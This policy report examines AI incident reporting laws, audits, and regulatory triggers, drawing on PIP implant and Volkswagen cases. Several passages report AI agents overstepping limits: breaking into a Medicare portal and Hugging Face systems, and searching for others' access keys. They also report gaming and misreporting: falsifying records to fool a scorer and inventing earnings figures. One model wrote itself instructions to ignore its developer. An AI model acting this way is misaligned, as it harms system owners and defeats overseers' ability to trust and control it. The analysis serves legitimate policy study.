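Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois Act closely follows the definitions in the other two state laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

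In Illinois, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, and correcting the report later is optional. Under the EU code, developers report more, including the chain of events and, eventually, an analysis of the root cause. Illinois reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but from 2029 the state will publish anonymised totals each year.

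It isn't clear that the Hugging Face attack would count under the Illinois definition. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, or that property damage came near the $1 billion needed to count as catastrophic. The attack might still qualify as deception. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, but the reasoning METR saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. The definition also excludes evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, though the exclusion may not apply because ExploitGym was designed to elicit break-ins. A cautious company would report the attack, but there is a respectable argument for not reporting it.

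The EU's triggers would catch some events that the American ones miss. Once the duty applies, a vendor whose hiring tool broke equality law by rejecting older applicants might have to report a serious incident, even though nobody was physically harmed. But the EU rules also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code's deadlines don't clearly cover a case in which AI agents filled a German wiki. Whether the AI Act covers models used only for research is also disputed.

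OpenAI announced its own framework on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

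The six cases Fried and Sabin describe show how much wider this trigger is. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In another, a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. Probably none of these would meet the harm thresholds in state law, though the second might raise the question of deception. Yet they are the sort of early warning a regulator would want. The weakness is that OpenAI decides which cases qualify and which track each belongs on, and can change or abandon the framework.

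### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
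| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | News has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that disclosure had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

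A 72-hour rule that covered the breach would have required a report by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email. But the Illinois rule probably wouldn't have covered it, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's framework, announced six days after the email, would probably have put the case on the slower track because it involved another organisation.

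A rule can shorten the first 54 days only by requiring developers to monitor their agents or search their logs regularly, because a reporting deadline that starts with discovery doesn't cover that period. Who receives the report also affects the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours, and the government then took days to pass the news upwards.

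A government review has since recommended a broader trigger. It told the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording would cover the Medicare breach whether or not anyone was harmed. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't publish the findings behind them. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

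### Why counts of incidents are not rates

One well-documented incident can disprove a general claim. If a developer's safety case assumed that its isolated agents couldn't communicate, the Hugging Face attack would refute that assumption, however many tests the agents had passed. Estimating how often something happens from incidents is much harder.

Even within this one event, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board joined, or 58%. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, about 2% of them joined. The 90% figure is the most useful for predicting what agents do once they have found such a group, and the 2% figure for estimating how many will end up in one. None of these figures gives the chance that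 the next evaluation will lead to an attack, because estimating that requires knowing how many similar evaluations ended without one.

Comparing companies is harder still, because a published count also depends on how carefully each company looks for incidents. Suppose company A has 100 incidents, detects 60 and reports half of those. Company B has 200, detects 20 and also reports half. The public sees 30 incidents at A and 10 at B, so B looks three times safer although it had twice as many incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs. A developer that never does such a review will have very little to disclose and may sincerely believe its agents behave well.

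The other drawback is that an investigation starts after something has gone wrong, often for people who never agreed to take part. Reports of near misses, in which nobody was harmed, can provide some of the same lessons earlier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to consider how such reporting could work for AI and how voluntary channels could operate alongside compulsory ones. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An engineer at an AI company who notices an agent testing the limits of its sandbox can usually report it only to their employer.

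## Does a good result for one object carry over to another?

A good result for one object is evidence about another only if a further premise connects them. For example, a sound release process makes a safe hiring tool more likely only if the vendor's staff follow it. Announcements of certificates and test scores often leave such premises out, as when ServiceNow presented a certificate for its management system as proof of what its AI can do.

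### From a sound process to a safe product

Anyone who infers a safe product from a sound process assumes that the controls catch nearly all serious faults and that staff follow the documented process when no auditor is there. The controls can miss too many serious faults even if everyone is honest.

Suppose a developer prepares 200 releases in a year, 10 of them defective. Its controls stop 9 of the 10, so it ships 191 releases, one of which is bad. An auditor picks 10 of the shipped releases at random and examines each one closely enough to recognise a defect. The chance of picking the bad one is:

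10 ÷ 191 ≈ 5%

The auditor would have to examine 96 releases for an even chance of finding it, and 182 for a 95% chance. The audit will therefore most likely find no defects, and the auditor can truthfully report that the controls mostly work, because they stopped 90% of the defective releases and more than 99% of the releases that shipped were sound.

Now suppose the bad release is a version of the hiring tool that makes 40,000 decisions, each about a different person, and gets 4% of them wrong:

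40,000 × 0.04 = 1,600 people

The auditor was right about the controls, but 1,600 people still received a wrong decision. The audit counted releases, while the harm depends on how many people each release affects. If the same release had made only 400 decisions, 16 people would have received a wrong one. An auditor worried about harm could start with the most widely used releases instead of choosing at random.

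The developer's own records will overstate how well the controls work, because they list the nine defects that the controls caught but not the one that nobody noticed. To estimate the real catch rate, an auditor could plant known faults in trial releases and count how many the controls catch. A precise estimate requires many faults. If the controls catch 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

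### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with a different gel from the one described in its documents. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants, according to *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, a note by Crown Office Chambers, a group of London barristers.

PIP needed a notified body's approval to sell its implants in the EU, and chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the history. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of the implants, based on a file that named a silicone gel from the American supplier Nusil. But PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002. French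 inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming. The auditors therefore saw the documented process rather than the one PIP used to make the implants.

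The EU case, C-219/15, arose from a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

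The EU Court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion but said that unlimited discretion would make their duties "a dead letter". It also held that their involvement is meant to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied. Whether patients can claim compensation from a notified body that fails in its duties depends on national law.

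So a notified body may rely on a sound process as evidence of a sound product until it has reason for doubt. The French courts had to decide when TÜV Rheinland had reason for doubt, and they took several attempts:

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Annulled the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
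| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a separate case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for failures during a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding of breach in the Aix-en-Provence case, but sent the question of damages to Lyon |

Most of the argument was about gel purchases. PIP deleted its orders of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but left the Nusil figures alone. These showed that it had bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The Cour de cassation agreed with the appeal court that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The appeal court had also found that asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the substitution.

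TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and could use gel from stock, so an auditor would have had to pick out the right orders and match them to the right products. The company said this made sense only if the auditor already suspected something. It also argued that, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers'. An auditor should still ask why a manufacturer bought none of its approved filling for a year while making 20,000 implants, although it is easier to pick out those two figures in hindsight.

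The two French appeal courts also disagreed about when TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the fraud, and the Cour de cassation faulted both rulings. The Aix-en-Provence court held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court thought TÜV Rheinland had no duty to make unannounced visits until September 2006, although it had found that the gel figures were already suspicious in 2004.

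Courts elsewhere mostly sided with TÜV Rheinland. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), the company counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also dismissed claims. It points out that it never tested the implants, because its job was to certify the quality management system, and that PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence, partly for defrauding it. The German courts in the Schmitt case also worked from different facts, since they understood that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. In France, the Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

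Comparing gel purchases with production tests whether the manufacturer follows its documented process, without anyone having to cut open an implant. A similar check is possible for the hiring tool. Suppose the vendor's file names a particular model, and the tool calls it once for each CV. If the tool scored 300,000 CVs last year but the developer billed the vendor for only 20,000 calls to that model, something else scored the other 280,000.

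### From a tested model to a safe system

Anyone who concludes that a system is safe because its model did well in tests is assuming that the system uses the same version of the model, with instructions and inputs similar to those in the tests, and that the system's other components don't add faults.

Suppose the hiring tool's model selects 40% of applicants from each of two groups when it receives the correct text of their CVs. The vendor's text extractor garbles 5% of the CVs from group A and 30% of those from group B, because many people in group B use a template that it can't read. If the tool rejects every garbled CV, the selection rates are:

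Group A: 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

Group B: 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

The impact ratio for group B is 0.28 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.74, although the model has no gap. A separate test of the extractor might also miss the problem if it measured only the overall error rate. Only a test that runs real CV files from both groups through the whole tool would show it directly.

A bad component can also be harmless in a particular system. A model that writes working cyberattacks poses little danger if the tool shows the employer only a number between 0 and 100. That may change if the vendor later gives the model access to email and a web browser.

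### The Volkswagen diesels

Testing the whole product avoids the problem of untested components, but the product may still behave differently outside the test. Every vehicle sold in the United States must have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions standards in the laboratory. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

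Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the emissions test. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the atmospheric pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on laboratory rollers can run at high speed for a long time without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when these readings matched the test, and made them less effective in normal driving.

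Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Their results raised questions, and the EPA and the Californian regulator then uncovered the software. In September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

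Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

The assessors in the PIP case examined the process, but a chemical test of the product could have exposed the fraud. Evidence from inside Volkswagen could have exposed its fraud, which a product test had missed. According to prosecutors, as reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, staff designed software with one mode for tests and another for the road, and voiced disagreements about the project at a meeting. An auditor with access to the software's design documents might have discovered the fraud years earlier, though a company hiding a crime is unlikely to volunteer those documents.

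Some AI models can also tell tests from ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do this, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. In that case there might be no design document or meeting for an auditor to find.

### From a good average to a correct decision

An average error rate gives the chance of an error in a particular case only if nothing else known about that case makes an error more or less likely, but in practice something usually does.

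Suppose the hiring tool gets 4% of its decisions wrong overall. One CV in ten has two columns, and the tool gets 31% of those wrong but only 1% of the others:

0.10 × 31% + 0.90 × 1% = 4%

An applicant with a two-column CV is therefore nearly eight times as likely to receive a wrong decision as the average suggests.

A tool can also be right about most applicants and still reject most of the good ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them would do it well. The tool selects 30 people, of whom 20 would do well and 10 would not. It has made 40 mistakes, by rejecting 30 good applicants and selecting 10 poor ones. It is therefore right 96% of the time, even though it has rejected 60% of the good applicants.

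Averaging over a longer period or a larger group can also hide a fault. In the example of the 200 releases, suppose that each of the 191 shipped releases makes 40,000 decisions and that only the bad one makes mistakes. The error rate for the whole year is 1,600 in 7.64 million, or about 0.02%. The developer could honestly publish that figure, even though the error rate for people whose applications went through the bad release was 4%.

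Even if an average applies to someone, it gives only a probability. A 4% error rate is a reason to expect that a rejection was correct if nobody knows anything more about the case. Once the applicant shows that the tool scrambled the dates on their CV, the reviewer has much better evidence, and an employer that responds by quoting the tool's overall accuracy hasn't addressed it.

### What does a bad result show about the other objects?

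A single bad product is weak evidence of a bad process, because a good process also lets some faults through. Suppose two developers each prepare 10 defective releases a year. A careful developer's controls catch each defect with a probability of 90%, and a careless developer's with a probability of 50%. The chances of bad releases getting out are:

| Bad releases shipped in a year | Careful developer | Careless developer |
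|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 99.9% |
| At least five | 0.2% | 62% |

Without other information, one bad release is weak evidence that a developer's controls are careless, but five would be strong evidence. The cause of a bad release can also be more informative than the number of them. If the developer skipped a required test and a manager signed the form anyway, that one case shows that the process failed, though not how often it fails.

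The Volkswagen case shows why investigators need to find the cause of a bad result. The researchers' road measurements showed that the cars polluted too much in use, but not whether the reason was a faulty part, a poor design or deliberate cheating. Once the regulators found the software, they knew the reason was cheating, which was a finding about the company as well as its cars.

A bad process doesn't prove that the product is bad either. A vendor with chaotic records may have a good hiring tool. But if the records were a large part of the evidence for the tool, the vendor has to supply other evidence, such as tests of the tool itself.

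The French courts similarly treated a bad result for PIP's process as a reason to look harder at its product. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation held that large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and the handling of complaints, were signs that the implants might not comply and justified an unannounced visit. The court found that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had instead played down the departures they recorded and recommended keeping the certification, while the subsidiary's relationship with PIP grew closer.

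A problem found in a model can affect many products built on it. If a model scores CVs lower when they mention a disability, every vendor that uses it to screen applicants has a reason to test its own tool. Some vendors may find that their instructions or filters prevent the problem.

How much a wrong decision reveals about other decisions depends on whether they share its cause. If a good applicant was rejected because nobody can predict job performance perfectly, we can learn almost nothing about other applicants from the error. If the hiring tool misread a common CV layout, the same fault probably affected other applicants. A legal flaw can affect even more decisions. In Robodebt, the reasoning in one successful appeal applied to every debt calculated from averaged income.

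### When can evidence about several objects be combined?

Evidence about different objects can support a single conclusion if it covers the same versions and period. A test of last year's model doesn't support a claim about a tool that has since switched models. A management certificate helps only if its scope includes the team that releases the tool.

Each link between the objects also needs its own evidence. To infer from a good model test that a hiring tool is fair, the vendor might show that the instructions in the test match those in the product and that the text extractor works equally well for different groups. Safety cases are designed to make such links explicit. Even when each link looks strong, the whole argument can be weaker. If an argument needs three premises that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 73% when they are independent and can be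 anywhere from 70% to 90% when they are not.

The checks should be able to fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. But if the second check misses 80% of the faults the first one missed, 8% get past both, so the second check adds little. Checks often miss the same faults when they rely on the same documents. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and its design file, but PIP supplied the documents for both. A delivery record from Nusil would have added more than another file from PIP, because PIP didn't control Nusil's record.

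Good results for one object also can't make up for a bad result for another that the conclusion depends on. If a vendor scored 95% in an audit of its procedures and its tool scored 40% in a test of CV reading, the average of 67.5% would not be useful, because the tool would still misread most applicants' CVs.

When two pieces of evidence conflict, someone has to find out why before combining them. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the tool reads 99% of CVs correctly, but 10% of the applicants who ask to see their data find mistakes. Both figures may be right, since people who suspect a mistake are more likely to ask. Or the vendor may have tested only tidy CVs. An evaluator could get a better idea of which explanation is correct by taking the original CVs of the applicants who found mistakes, plus a random sample of others from the same weeks, and running them through the version of the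 tool that scored them.

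## Should rules attach to the company, the model or the use?

An AI law needs a **trigger** (the fact that brings someone under the law) and duties for whoever it covers. The trigger might be spending a billion dollars on research, training a very large model or using software to hire people. In the running example, a law triggered by research spending would cover the developer of the language model but not the vendor of the hiring tool. A law triggered by use in hiring would cover the vendor and the employer, and might require nothing of the developer.

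### Three positions

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating frontier AI is more like regulating banking than drugs. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through something the manufacturer does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Some of the AI dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe don't come from a model's features, such as a spy stealing a secret training method or managers quietly abolishing a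 body meant to prevent such thefts. Other dangers involve several models. A developer might have a skilled agent that knows no secret biology and a weaker model that knows some, and testing each separately could miss what they can do together.

Defenders of model-based rules want the law to apply to models that cross a threshold, usually of training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model) and sometimes of measured capability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure and verify. CSET adds that a high threshold spares small developers, because the largest training runs are so expensive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties, most of which use a compute threshold. It calls the threshold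 an "initial filter", a term from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, because a model that crosses it isn't necessarily dangerous but should be examined. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

The third position starts from the claim, made by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in a 2024 essay, that safety is not a property of a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. The danger depends on the link the sender adds and on who receives the email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters. Their essay is about defences rather than what should trigger a law, but its reasoning favours rules on systems and uses. Koonin (2026), written by a physicist at the Hoover Institution,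 supports a similar division on practical grounds. It considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate AI use within its borders, but much harder to control development at the global frontier, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

### Can anyone see the danger before deployment?

A rule that applies before release is most useful if tests can identify dangerous models in time. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that the tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts succeed with the model's help. Even a low score is reassuring only if the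 evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for the hiring tool, because the tool's fairness depends partly on things that don't exist yet when the developer tests the model. The argument is much weaker for a model that has learned in training to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users generally can't detect such a fault and may be its victims.

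They also object to making dangerous capabilities the trigger. If the law covers a developer only once it finds such a capability, the developer has a reason not to look. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer will almost certainly know that it has done a very large training run.

One difficulty with use-based rules is deciding what counts as a use. Texas legislators considered HB 1709 in 2025, a bill covering AI decisions that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A defender of use-based rules can reply that the bill was badly drafted. The EU's AI Act also classifies most high-risk systems by use, but it avoids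 some of this problem by exempting narrow procedural tasks.

If tests reliably identified the models that later caused serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weaker. If many models failed those tests, were released with few safeguards and did no harm, rules that apply before release would be harder to justify.

### Does the danger come from a few companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A law aimed at so few companies would let regulators concentrate their limited expertise without regulating start-ups. A large developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. Regulators could also spot this easily with so few companies to watch.

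The approach would work less well if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. CAISI's tests provide some evidence that this spread has already begun. The freely downloadable GLM-5.2 roughly matched the cyber abilities of an American model only four months older. Someone who downloads it spends almost nothing on research, so they would never reach a $1 billion spending threshold.

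The best reply from supporters of company-based rules is that society would still need to know what the newest models can do. If a frontier developer has to disclose a model's new ability to attack networks, everyone else has about four months to strengthen their defences before a similar model is free to download. That reply would be much weaker if that gap shrank to a few weeks, or if a company spending $50 million a year built a model as capable as the leading ones. A gap of several years would strengthen the case for company-based rules.

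The US executive branch is considering one version of the company-based approach, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, and the organisation would enforce those rules directly. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The main criticisms are that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle developers.

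### Does compute still track capability?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would, two years later, take:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

An equally capable model would then fall well below the threshold. Cheaper computing would also let more companies cross it with models that were no longer remarkable. Regulators can revise the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

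Revising a training-compute threshold doesn't help much if capability comes from something other than training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to reason, which a training threshold doesn't count. Caputo (2025) argued in a draft paper that evidence was growing that developers could no longer rely on ever larger initial training runs. These observations are from 2025 or earlier, so regulators should check them against current models.

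It is also unclear which operations count towards a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data and 1 × 10^25 on failed runs. The final run alone is below a threshold of 10^26, but the total of 1.05 × 10^26 is above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another.

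Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a filter doesn't have to measure danger precisely as long as it lets very few dangerous models through, and that nobody has yet found a better technical measure. Researchers could check how many it lets through by counting how many of the models that scored highest on tests of dangerous capabilities were below the threshold. If only one in fifty were, the filter would be useful even if it also caught many harmless models, but if one in three were, regulators would need another trigger.

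### Can harm occur before anything is sold?

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report, which found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model also got into the systems of three real companies during a test, and that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Models can therefore cause harm before they are sold, and the dispute now is whether European law covers that harm.

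On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the Commission's AI Office had sent developers requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

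Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Two days later there was no sign that it had done so. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

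The main legal obstacle is the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act. Under the exemption, which the safety organisation Apollo Research quotes, the Act does "not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore very clearly doesn't cover development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

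There are several arguments on the other side:

- **The escape.** An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The difficulty is that the exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and an escape is not a release in any ordinary sense.
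- **The life cycle.** The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This argument is strongest for a model that the company goes on to sell. It is weaker for the internal model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI has since deactivated.
- **Internal use.** Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a company may put a system into service by giving it to its own staff, because the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the exemption for testing ends when staff start using the system for real work, though a separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research.

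The argument from internal use would help the Commission more with an agent that writes a company's code than with the Hugging Face agents, which were clearly in a test. The Act's wording is also a problem for the argument, because the main provision on scope covers AI systems that a company sells or puts into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The law firm Weil reads the Act more narrowly, saying that purely internal models are generally outside it unless they are essential for providing a product or service, or affect people's rights.

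The AI Office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut the model down and are using another. An order to withdraw OpenAI's research model would now achieve nothing, and the company could keep testing other models in the same way. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for supervising the company.

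Defenders of model-based rules can reply that the gap comes from tying the rules to the market. California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold, but it applies to companies that train such models and expressly covers the risks of internal use. Defenders of use-based rules can point out that breaking into computers is already illegal, whether a person or an AI does it. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Such a lawsuit can compensate victims and deter carelessness, but it starts only after someone has been harmed.

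If EU judges rule that the AI Act covers these tests, Europe will have less need of a separate law for frontier companies. If they rule that it doesn't, legislators will have to either extend the Act to the most capable models whether or not they are placed on the market, or regulate the developers directly.

### How existing laws combine the three

Most laws don't fit neatly into one position, because the trigger can concern one thing and the duties another.

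| Law | Trigger | What the duties mainly concern |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | The company's framework and how it follows it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same, with an annual audit |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A general-purpose model on the EU market, normally trained with more than 10^25 operations | The model's risks and how the developer manages them |
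| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use or type of product | The product |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Use in hiring or promotion | The tool's selection rates |

In Illinois, for example, the size of a training run and the company's revenue determine whether the law applies, but the audit covers how the company behaves.

The choice of trigger still matters, as four hypothetical companies show:

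| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue | Spending on advanced AI research | Full SB 53 duties? | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI developer | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors | 3 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Large technology company | 4 × 10^25 | $80 billion | $2 billion | No | Yes |
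| Hiring-tool vendor | None | $20 million | None | No | No |

The start-up could have an extremely dangerous model and still avoid the fuller duties, because it has nothing to sell yet. A trigger based on spending would cover the start-up, but it would also cover the large technology company, even if that company's research had produced nothing dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law triggered by a model but imposing duties on the whole company is a sensible intermediate step. Disputes about measuring compute matter less under this approach, because one model clearly above the threshold is enough for the law to apply to the whole company. The law could then also cover the company's smaller models, security and staff.

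A well-chosen trigger doesn't guarantee that the duties are strict enough. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. In Europe, developers must reduce systemic risks, but *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that regulators still depend partly on developers' own definitions. Companies don't have to disclose, as decisions, what they mean by "safe" or why they stopped testing when they did. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without requiring every company to make the same choices.

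## Who should assess each object, with what access and how often?

The access an assessor needs depends on the object being assessed. An auditor needs the complaint files, but not the model's weights, to check whether the hiring-tool vendor answers complaints. A tester may need the weights to check whether the model could attack a network.

| Object | Skills | Least access that can support a verdict | What makes the result stale | Fitting report |
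|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation: its management system | Auditing, and enough knowledge of AI to tell whether a control suits the risk | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | A change of scope, a reorganisation, or staff who stop following procedures | A certificate with its scope, and a list of failings |
| Organisation: a frontier developer's claim about its risks | Model testing, security, and knowledge of how companies make decisions | Internal models, unredacted records and private conversations with staff | A more capable internal model, new permissions for AI agents, or weaker monitoring | A reasoned opinion that states what the auditor took on trust |
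| Product | Testing, law, and knowledge of the use, such as recruitment | The whole tool as sold, its technical file and its logs | A new model, text extractor, set of instructions or purpose | A verdict on one version for one purpose, with test results |
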